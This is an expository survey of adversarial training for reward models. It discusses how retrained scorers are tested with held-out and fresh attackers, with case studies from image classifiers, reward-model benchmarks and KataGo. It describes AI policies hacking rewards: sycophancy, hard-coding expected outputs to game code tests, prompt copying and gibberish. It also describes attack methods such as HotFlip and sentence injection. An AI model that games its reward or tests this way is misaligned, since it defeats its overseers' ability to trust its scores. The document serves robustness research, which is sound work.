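Researchers who study image classifiers have seen an attack fail even though the classifier was still vulnerable. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can fool a classifier, and adversarial training adds such altered images to the training data with their correct labels. The fast gradient sign method needs the least computation to make them. It computes how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel's value by a fixed small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps within the same limit and recomputes the direction each time.

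Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A classifier trained with the single-step attack labelled 85% of unaltered test images correctly. Against an attack with 50 steps and 10 random starting points, its accuracy was 0%.

The collapse happened within a few passes through the data, and testing with the single-step attack did not reveal it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that accuracy against the single-step attack rose suddenly, on both training and test images, just as accuracy against a ten-step attack fell. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network had learned to make its gradient useless for finding harmful changes. Altered images could still fool it, but one step along the gradient no longer led to them.

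Wong and colleagues offer the related explanation that the training examples were too uniform. The single-step attack moved each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network became robust to changes of exactly those sizes. The multi-step attack then succeeded with changes of sizes in between. Bukharin and colleagues similarly suspected that their exploits lacked variety.

When Wong and colleagues started the single-step attack from a random point within the limit, accuracy against the strong attack rose from 0% to 44%, and a slightly larger step brought it to 46%. Training with a seven-step attack in a similar set-up gave 51% but took more than five times as long. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce real robustness, but the same attack is a poor test of whether it has. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running a five-step attack on one small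 batch of training images after each pass through the data.

Reward models have no equally convenient check. In the image case, both attacks search the same small region around a photograph whose correct label is known, so the multi-step attack is a more thorough version of the other. Reward models have no agreed region of possible answers to search, and the second attacker also needs a reliable way to recognise a bad answer.

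### What 128 failures can prove

Suppose that the final attack fails on all 128 test prompts. If these were independent trials, each with success probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success would be $(1-p)^{128}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/128} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The rule of three approximates the limit after $n$ trials without a success as $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Here that gives $3/128 \approx 2.3\%$.

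Even this limit would be worryingly high in reinforcement learning. If an ordinary policy produced exploits at a tenth of that rate, 10,000 sampled answers would include about 23 exploits, and training would make each more likely. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a successful attack.

The trials are also far from independent. They tend to succeed or fail together because one trained attacker wrote all the answers. If the attacker never learned that missing punctuation raises the score, it won't use that exploit on any prompt. Before retraining, Adv-RM succeeded on nearly all prompts, which suggests that an attacker that has learned an exploit can use it on almost any prompt.

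A standard correction, which Afrin and Shihab apply to panels of judges, converts $n$ correlated observations into a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes on two prompts. With $\rho = 0.01$, the 128 prompts are equivalent to about 56 independent trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is 5%. With $\rho = 0.1$, they are equivalent to about nine, and the limit is 27%. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no successes, but it shows that even a small correlation weakens the result.

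Testing more prompts would only help estimate how often this particular attacker would succeed on similar prompts. A developer usually wants to know what share of attackers would find a gap. Only one attacker has been tested, so the corresponding upper limit on that share is 95%. If ten separately trained attackers all failed, the limit would be 26%. Getting it below 5% would require 59 attackers, all of which failed. At Adv-RM's compute per attacker, that would take about 11,300 GPU-hours, 17 times as many as the whole method uses. These attackers would still share an objective and a starting model, so their failures would provide little evidence about other kinds of attackers.

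### The evidence from longer policy training

The best reply to these doubts is that the retrained reward models also held up against ordinary policies. An ordinary policy is rewarded only for raising the target's score, not for making a second model disagree. It can exploit mistakes that both reward models share, so it can't get stuck the way the Adv-RM attacker can. According to judge models that had no part in the attack, policies trained on the retrained reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. If retraining had left shared mistakes within easy reach, the policies should have deteriorated about as early as they did before. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from other adversarial training methods: policies drifted less from their starting model and did better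 with a judge.

This is evidence that adversarial retraining does more than defeat its own attacker, but it covers only exploits that an ordinary policy can find. That policy and the attacker both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so both could miss an exploit that this model almost never writes.

The ordinary policy was also a weak attacker before retraining. Even when trained for three times the best number of steps, it met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of test prompts in the synthetic setting. Bukharin and colleagues describe many of its answers as good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Since it rarely produced severe exploits when the gaps were open, its failure to produce them after retraining is weak evidence that the gaps have closed. The longer period of stable training is better evidence about the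 milder exploits that ordinary policies do find, but it is as consistent with retraining having delayed those exploits as with it having closed the gaps that allow them.

Some of the improvement may come from showing the reward model a wider range of bad answers, rather than from the attacker. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with other methods, including RRM, which adds training comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts. RRM made policy training considerably more stable without searching for exploits, though not as stable as Adv-RM did.

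In a test by another group, repairing reward models with Adv-RM reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained policies on the repaired models and measured particular kinds of exploitation, including sycophancy (how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees) and gaming code tests (for example, by writing the expected outputs into the program). For Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on the ordinary reward model and 47.6% after training on the repaired one. The rates for code gaming were 3.8%, 56.9% and 36.4%. Retraining thus prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in code gaming.

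Beigi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little incentive to make Adv-RM perform well. But the pattern was similar across three language models, and the surviving exploits were familiar and within reach of an ordinary policy. They attribute these exploits to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same training data. Their own attacker does not rely on a second reward model, and retraining on its exploits reduced the rates further, to 43.1% for sycophancy and 32.3% for code gaming. That is consistent with their diagnosis, but most of the exploitation left after Adv-RM persisted, so shared biases in the search can explain only part of it.

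## Attack methods held out from retraining

Adv-RM's attacker stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, but its failure had several possible explanations. A developer can rule some of them out by retraining the reward model against one group of attacks and comparing the success rate of a second, held-out group before and after. If the reward model has learned something general about bad answers, the held-out attacks should fail more often too. If they succeed as often as before, it has learned only about the attacks it saw. If they succeed more often, retraining may have opened a new gap or widened an old one.

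This test also avoids a problem with watching a policy, where an exploit can become more common even though the exploit's score hasn't changed. A held-out attack searches the same way before and after retraining, so any change in its success, apart from chance, comes from the reward model's scores.

### What developers hold out

Researchers use "held out" for tests of very different difficulty. The easiest test holds out only examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with data that mixed three kinds of manipulation (paraphrases, inserted patterns and planted backdoor triggers). 70% of the data was for training a repair and 30% for testing it. All three kinds appear in both sets, so a good result shows that the repair works on new examples of the kinds of manipulation used to train it.

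A stricter test holds out prompts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes attacks on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The researchers searched for token strings that raised the scores of eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, then added the same strings to eight solutions from 2025. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strings had a stable effect on the 2024 solutions but did not carry over to the 2025 ones. New prompts can thus separate a general weakness from one that depends on a particular text, but they do not test other kinds of attack.

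A test can hold out an exploit family, for example by retraining against copied prompts and testing with gibberish. It can also hold out a search method, by finding the training exploits with one procedure and the test exploits with another. The strictest test holds out both, because two procedures can find the same family. For example, if a program finds prompt copying and the developer retrains against it, a human tester who later tries prompt copying has changed only the search method.

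Near-duplicate attacks can make any of these tests too easy. Suppose a suite contains ten attacks, all of which work before retraining. Six are variants of prompt copying (verbatim, in capitals, with synonyms and so on) that exploit the same mistake, and the other four each exploit a different mistake. The developer retrains against verbatim copying, which repairs the mistake behind all six variants, and tests the remaining nine attacks. Five now fail, so the held-out success rate falls from 100% to 44%. Retraining repaired only one of the five mistakes, but the drop could be mistaken for broad transfer.

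Automatic checks for overlap between training and test data catch only the most obvious cases. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reserves whole data sources for testing and looks for identical prompts by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text. Changing one comma changes the hash, so the check misses reworded prompts.

Attacks that look different can also be related. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compared reward models under ten kinds of altered text in two broad classes, and found that models vulnerable to one class were generally vulnerable to the other. How strongly the two were related varied with the subject matter. If two attack families succeed and fail together across many reward models, testing both provides little more evidence than testing one.

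### Transfer between attacks on text scorers

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, reports an unusually complete test of this kind. It covers reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers, which find passages that may answer a query, and rerankers, which read each of those passages together with the query and sort them. All three produce scores, so the same attacks apply to each.

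Three of the attacks edit a bad text until it scores well:

- Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- HotFlip uses the gradient of the score to estimate which replacement tokens would raise it most, so the attacker needs access to the model's weights.
- The masked-language-model attack uses a separate model to propose words that fit the context, and keeps the replacements that raise the score.

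Two other attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence. Query injection, which applies only to retrievers and rerankers, adds the user's query to an irrelevant passage.

The researchers compared five training methods. For rudimentary edits, HotFlip and sentence injection, they made a single change to a training text $y$ to get $y'$, and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

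$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero unless the change raised the score, and $w$ sets the strength of the training. Another method applies one step of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack from image classification, to the token embeddings. The remaining method trains the model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. A combined version uses all of these methods except paraphrasing.

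This training is milder than the retraining loop described earlier, because nobody searches for complete exploits or labels them. The test attacks are much stronger than the training edits and can make hundreds of changes in succession. So even a test that uses the same attack as training includes long sequences of edits that were held out from training.

To test reward models, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen answer and three rejected ones. They tried each editing attack on all 300 rejected answers and counted a success when it made the rejected answer outscore the chosen one. For sentence injection, they added sentences to the chosen answer and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained at medium strength.

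| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Masked language model | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Sentence injection | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

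Sentence injection is the only attack for which retraining nearly closed the gap. Its success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03% after injection training, even though the test sentences were new. But the model was trained on this same attack, so the result covers only one attack family and one search method. When training left sentence injection out, its success rate stayed between 1.79% and 2.23%, not far below the original 2.33%. The held-out editing attacks in the table all still succeeded at least 73.7% of the time.

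HotFlip training lowered HotFlip's own success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, but lowered the masked-language-model attack's rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%. That is a drop from 298 successes in 300 to 291, which could almost be chance. Combined training did no better against this attack, the only one in the table that it held out. The other attacks had much lower success rates under combined training, but it had trained on them.

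Some protection did transfer. At the strongest setting, HotFlip training cut the success of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 30.3%, about as far as training on rudimentary edits did (29.7%). However, both attacks tend to leave garbled text, so they may be nearly the same test for a reward model, which can resist both by learning to mark down garbled text. The masked-language-model attack leaves more readable text, and it still succeeded 89.7% of the time against the HotFlip-trained reward model.

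### Training strength and robustness

Tamber and colleagues also trained models at weak, medium and strong settings and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently robustness rose with strength. The correlation is 1 if robustness rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step, regardless of the size of the changes. They measured robustness to editing attacks mainly by the number of edits needed, and robustness to injections by the success rate.

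For the reward model, the correlation between the strength of HotFlip training and robustness to the masked-language-model attack was 0.72. The attack now needs more edits to succeed, but the table shows that it still succeeds almost as often as before. Retraining has therefore made these exploits harder to carry out without closing the gap. A developer would miss this transfer by looking only at the success rates, or overestimate it by looking only at the correlations.

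Adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness to held-out attacks. Rerankers trained more strongly on rudimentary edits became more vulnerable to sentence injection (the correlation between training strength and injection success was 0.32). Injection succeeded 21.1% of the time without adversarial training and 28.9%, 23.0% and 23.4% of the time at the three training strengths. Training rerankers on sentence injection at medium strength nearly eliminated that attack, cutting its success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9% to 100% and that of rudimentary edits from 94.2% to 96.2%. These results look most like relocation, since the gap for one attack family closes while other families become slightly easier to exploit.

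For the reward model, the only evidence of relocation is weaker. Sentence injection succeeded 2.33% of the time against the baseline model, and 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of the time after PGD training at the weak, medium and strong settings. An effect of PGD should not disappear at medium strength and then return. Control retraining with several random seeds would show how much these rates vary without PGD, but the comparison has only one baseline model. The success criterion is also very sensitive, since it counts an injected sentence that raises a good answer's score by a thousandth of a point.

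Before sampling the 100 prompts, the researchers removed every prompt on which any of the models already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one. This makes the comparison fair, because every model starts from a correct ranking on the same prompts. But it also means the table can't show new errors that retraining caused without any attack. Average accuracy over two benchmarks offers some reassurance, since it was 63.3% before adversarial training and 62.9% after the combined version. Still, retraining could have caused new errors while correcting about as many old ones.

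The test also depends on the rejected answer still being worse after editing. If an answer is wrong because it gives the wrong year, a masked language model might suggest the right one, and the edited answer would deserve its higher score. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that many single replacements of this kind may be valid in context. Some of the 97% may not be exploits, although it would be surprising if most were real improvements.

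### Policies as a held-out attacker

An ordinary policy is also a held-out attacker, because none of the five training methods used one. Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on reward models with and without combined adversarial training. Policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models generally moved less per token from their starting point. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers on about 1,800 prompts.

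With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, the judge preferred the policy trained with the medium-strength reward model 46.3% of the time and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time; the rest were ties. With a coefficient of 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, the first policy's average advantage was 0.07 with the lower coefficient and 0.10 with the higher one. Both advantages are statistically significant but small.

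It is less clear that the improvement came from preventing exploitation. If the ordinary reward model had been badly overoptimised, loosening the KL penalty should have made the policy trained on it worse. Instead, lowering the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.01 raised that policy's average advantage over the untrained model from 0.21 to 0.29. Further optimisation still seemed to be helping at the end of these runs, so adversarial training may have had little overoptimisation to prevent.

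The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary comparisons (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain part of the gain. But the high-strength model was barely more accurate than the original (67.1%), and its policies did about as well as the medium-strength model's. Something other than benchmark accuracy, most plausibly robustness, seems to have helped. An experiment that continued training until the ordinary policy clearly deteriorated would be more informative about gaps.

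### Held-out exploit families

Two other projects held out types of exploit instead of types of edit, though neither used retraining as its main method. Beigi and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate network, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During policy training, they multiplied each answer's score by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its score and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%.

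They trained the auditor on one kind of exploitation at a time and measured all three:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Answer length (tokens) | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy 89% as much as an auditor trained on sycophancy did, but it reduced code gaming only 23% as much as an auditor trained on code gaming did. A developer who held out only one of the two would therefore conclude that the defence generalises well or poorly depending on which one they chose.

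The families were held out, but the exploits were always found by the same method, training a policy to score highly while evading the auditor. An auditor trained on one attacker's outputs may also have seen traces of other exploits. When Beigi and colleagues trained this attacker only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. Since the reward model never changed, the held-out results show how well a detector transfers, which may differ from how well retraining would.

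*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a bad one designed to fool a reward model. The bad answers follow 13 patterns. Eight concern law, policy and compliance, such as citing fake authorities or removing necessary caveats. The other five are general, such as answering a different question or hiding an error behind polished writing. The answers in the legal pairs are almost equal in length, so a reward model can't choose correctly just by preferring the shorter one.

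HARVE repairs a reward model without further training. The model's score is a weighted sum $r = w \cdot h$ of its final internal features $h$. Liu and colleagues collected pairs in which the reward model preferred the bad answer and calculated the average difference in features between the bad and good answers. They then reduced the part of $w$ that pointed in those directions. They did this for the three or four legal patterns on which each model did worst, and tested the remaining patterns separately.

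Averaged over eight reward models, accuracy on the targeted patterns rose from 62% to 86%, while accuracy on the other patterns rose by only about one point. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on these other patterns improved for all eight models, but their detailed results show that it fell for three. On polished but flawed answers, which the repair never used, accuracy fell for four of the eight. The largest falls were 4.7 points, or nine pairs out of 193. These falls could reflect a small amount of relocation, or the repair may have removed some useful information along with the exploit.

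They also retrained the reward models on a mixture of exploit pairs and ordinary comparisons, which is much closer to adversarial retraining. The exploits came from the legal part of the benchmark, so only the five general patterns were truly held out. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, the effect on held-out patterns depended on the mixing ratio. Its accuracy on polished but flawed answers fell from 71.5% to 64.8% with three ordinary pairs per exploit pair, but rose to 76.2% with five. Accuracy on the targeted patterns was about 84% at both ratios. The first result suggests that retraining relocated the gap, while the second suggests that the improvement transferred.

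### Held-out tasks and benchmarks

Other tests change the task or the source of the data but don't specify the kind of mistake. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to turn correct steps of mathematical solutions into wrong ones that the reward model would accept. The generator received a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it rejected and −1 for a step that was still correct. An automatic check against a reference solution determined which steps were wrong. They trained the reward model on correct steps and on errors from current and past generators, so that it would keep detecting old errors.

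All the training problems came from one dataset, MATH. For testing, four language models solved problems with the reward model's guidance. On MATH problems, they did slightly worse on average than with the best earlier process reward model (88.5% against 89.3%). They did better on two other benchmarks, JEEBench (67.7% against 64.6%) and OlympiadBench (78.6% against 73.4%), and somewhat better overall on science problems. In one chemistry problem, the reward model detected that the solver had not converted centimetres to metres.

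Juneja and colleagues then used their reward model to train a policy, Gemma-3-12B. The policy's accuracy on JEEBench rose from 43.2% to 58.6%, compared with 51.6% when trained with the earlier process reward model. Because JEEBench problems have known answers, an increase in accuracy can't itself be an exploit of the reward model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* provides indirect evidence of generalisation to new kinds of errors, which is how the accompanying lay summary describes the result. The test used new problems and errors made by other models, so it did hold out the source of mistakes. But the paper didn't sort errors by kind and keep some kinds out of training, so a new physics problem could contain the same sign error as an old algebra problem.

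*ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, used harmful requests to repair both a reward model and a policy. A language model composed each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks how to make a deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. The language model also wrote a harmful answer and a safe one to each request. The researchers retrained the reward model on the cases where it had overrated harmful answers, then used the retrained reward model to train the policy.

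When the search was repeated after retraining, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This test used the same attack as the retraining, and because both the policy and the reward model had changed, it can't show how much of the fall came from the reward model. Tests on other developers' benchmarks are better evidence. On DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. After training with the repaired reward model, the policy's share of safe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%.

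The test requests were new, but they probably overlap in subject with the requests used for the repair, and neither benchmark shows which kinds of attack were absent from the repair. A general bias toward refusals would also raise these scores. On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the reward model's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, and the share that the policy wrongly refused rose from 7% to 10%. The reward model may now score refusals slightly too high, but a drop this small can't explain most of the improvement.

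### The limits of choosing attacks in advance

A developer has to choose held-out attacks before seeing how they perform, and can choose only attacks that somebody has thought of. Tamber and colleagues say that covering every known attack is not achievable. For example, they did not try replacing words with synonyms from a list. Liang and colleagues designed ARES for coherent requests and say it does not defend against optimised token strings added to a prompt.

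Attacks that nobody has invented yet are a more serious problem. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find text that is not in any human language but that reward models score highly. According to the paper, no earlier attack had used reinforcement learning to find such text. A developer who built a test suite from earlier reinforcement learning attacks would have had no reason to include such text.

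The remaining mistakes may also be the hardest to think of. Juneja and colleagues found that their reward model often accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms did not alternate. They suspect their generator rarely produced such errors. They found the weakness by reading solutions the reward model had wrongly accepted. A held-out test would have revealed it only if someone had already thought to include errors of this kind.

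Designers of test suites tend to pick well-known attacks, which reward-model developers also know about, so the held-out families are not a random sample. Even if a developer could draw exploit families at random from all those that matter, and four held-out families all failed, the 95% upper limit on the share of families that still work would be about 53%, using the earlier calculation for separately trained attackers. With 13 families, it would be 21%.

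Publishing a good suite makes this worse, because developers will retrain against it and its attacks will no longer be held out. Fixed sets of answers, such as the pairs in HARVE's benchmark, are especially prone to this. The searches that Tamber and colleagues ran are less prone to it, since HotFlip and the masked language model look for new edits against each retrained reward model. But they look only for edits, so if retraining makes the reward model overrate one-line answers, they probably won't find that flaw. An attacker that learns what to write from the new scores at least has a chance of finding it.

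## Fresh attackers trained against the retrained model

A fresh attacker can find exploits that nobody has thought of. It adjusts its answers to raise the scores they get from the retrained reward model. Replaying old attacks is a much weaker test, because retraining lowered the scores of those answers.

The same weakness has appeared in tests of other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

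A gap remains if a fresh attacker succeeds, but an attacker may also fail because of where it started, how it searched or how long it ran.

### Four kinds of fresh attacker

Continuing to train the old attacker usually takes the least compute. It can already produce exploits, so a small change may be enough if retraining blocked only the versions in the training data, but it tends to stay close to its existing exploit. Wolf and colleagues describe two related risks for policies that carry over from one round of RLHF to the next: they may lose so much of their randomness that they stop exploring, and they may keep bad behaviours that further training can't remove. If a continued policy still copies prompts, it may therefore be repeating an old behaviour that the retrained reward model no longer rewards. Comparing the scores of copied prompts with those of ordinary answers would show whether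 the reward model still scores copying higher.

A developer can also restart the same method with a new random seed to see how much the earlier result depended on chance. Changing the seed doesn't remove the method's blind spots, though. In Adv-RM, for example, the attacker's objective steers it away from exploits that both reward models overrate.

A different search method may avoid those blind spots, but it needs tuning against the retrained model. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 configurations of one learned attack. The strongest 5% of configurations overlapped little from one defence to another. Settings that worked best against the old reward model may therefore produce a weak attacker against the new one, which would make the retraining look better than it is.

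People can reason about why an exploit worked. A tester who learns that answers copying the prompt once scored well might try summarizing the prompt next. But people can try far fewer answers than a program can, and they are less likely to try gibberish.

### Freezing a learned reward and starting again

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and they credit a 2018 study of Atari games with a half-page version. They studied systems that train a policy and a reward network together. The policy acts, a labeller compares short clips of its behaviour, the reward network learns from the comparisons, and the cycle repeats. Researchers had mostly judged such systems by the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward network. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward network, trained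 a new policy on it from random initial weights, and measured the new policy's true reward. They could measure it exactly because they had generated the preference labels from a known reward function.

One environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forward without wasting effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the researchers varied the original policy's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward networks and then five new policies on each network. With longer training, the original policies performed better but the new policies performed worse. The original policies' performance was therefore a misleading guide to which reward networks could train another policy.

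McKinney and colleagues suggest that the heavily trained policies mostly ran well, so the comparisons contained few examples of the stages between bad and good running. The reward network then gave poor guidance to a new policy that could not yet run.

A second environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, shows a different failure. The policy earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy spent most of its time doing so, which left little information about the outer room in the comparisons, and the reward network gave some cells there falsely high rewards. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly changed the original policies' performance,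 so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

Only the failure in the grid is clearly an exploit. A policy that has merely failed to learn gets a low reward-model score as well as a low gold score, so a test with fresh policies should record both. Failure to learn matters less with language models, because a new policy starts from a model that can already write competent answers.

These experiments were small and used simple true rewards. In a smaller grid, extra training of the original policy did not noticeably harm the new policies. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging reward networks may not help at larger scale. The list-format bias that Eisenstein and colleagues found across five reward models is a reason to take that caution seriously.

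### New policies on repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work as their reason for testing their repaired rewards on newly initialised policies. They used three random seeds in each of the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations. When they trained the new policies for as many steps as during the repair, average performance was close to the best achievable in all three simulations.

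The insulin task is the most informative. Its original reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, and policies trained on it sacrificed the patient's health to save money. The repaired reward eventually failed under much longer training, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

That is sensible advice for using the reward, but it shows a limit of the repair. The repair loop collected comparisons only on behaviour that policies reached within that number of steps, so the reward was never directly corrected on behaviour they might learn later. Scoring the late behaviour with the original reward would help show whether the repair introduced the mistake behind the decline.

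Each task also had only three policies. Even if all three did well, the upper limit on the share of seeds that would fail is 63% at 95% confidence, by the earlier calculation for separately trained attackers. These results are encouraging evidence that a repair can survive a restart, but they don't rule out frequent failures.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The clearest evidence from repeated rounds comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

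*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe until the attacker captured it. KataGo's developer then started some of its training games from positions based on this attack, and the original attacker gradually stopped winning. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

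In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network. One started from an older ring attacker, and the other from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. The second found a new exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the training data. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to 0%.

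Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and made a larger ring than the original attacker had. Without this attacker, both gaps would have seemed almost closed.

In the KataGo developer's defence, at most a few tenths of a percent of the training games were adversarial. Tseng and colleagues used far more. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the new program. They also trained two other attackers against the final program without using any of the intermediate versions. In a third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

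The table shows the attackers' win rates at different numbers of visits by the defending program. The compute column gives each attacker's training compute, including all earlier training, as a share of the defending program's training compute. A dash means the results described here include no figure for that setting.

| Defence | Starting point of attacker | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
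|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Older ring attacker | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Older ring attacker | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from round eight | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Original ring attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
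| Vision transformer | Original ring attacker | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The last compute figure is high because Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer only briefly. The additional training that adapted the attacker to it took less compute than training the transformer.

The nine rounds provided some protection. At 4,096 visits, the two separate attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, compared with the original attacker's 97% against the undefended program. But the attacker from the ninth round, which had trained through every earlier round, still won 59% of the time, so testing with only the two separate attackers might have made the final program seem safe at that many visits.

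The attackers in rounds five, six and eight of the nine also did poorly against programs that used 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped retraining when the attack failed might have stopped at any of these points. Yet the ninth attacker later beat all three programs, even when they searched much further. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attackers had become stuck refining a mediocre strategy, and two of them had also trained for a relatively short time.

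The later attackers seem to have moved to gaps that already existed and learned to reach them, rather than using gaps that retraining created. The ninth attacker beat every earlier version of the program, including versions from before most of the retraining. KataGo's developer also found that older networks misjudged the two-stone positions.

Most of the reliable attacks were still ring attacks that differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players see these as the same trick and can answer them all in much the same way, but the program learned to answer one version and not the others. Grouping exploits by how they look to people can therefore make retraining seem to fix more than it does, because what people regard as one mistake may be several separate weaknesses in the network.

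The difference between replaying an attack and adapting it was especially large for the vision transformer. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but after further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the transformer was a much stronger player. In later work on Go, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network against the existing ring attacker. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to a set of known ring positions. Neither result shows how the hybrid would fare against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

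Online players found new ring positions, which KataGo's developer added to the training data. A human expert also reproduced several of the computer-discovered attacks by hand.

### From Go programs to reward models

Go favours the defender in some ways. The rules allow only a limited number of moves, the program plays far better than people, and every game has a definite result. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings. A reward model must score almost any text, and the quality of an answer is harder to check than the winner of a game.

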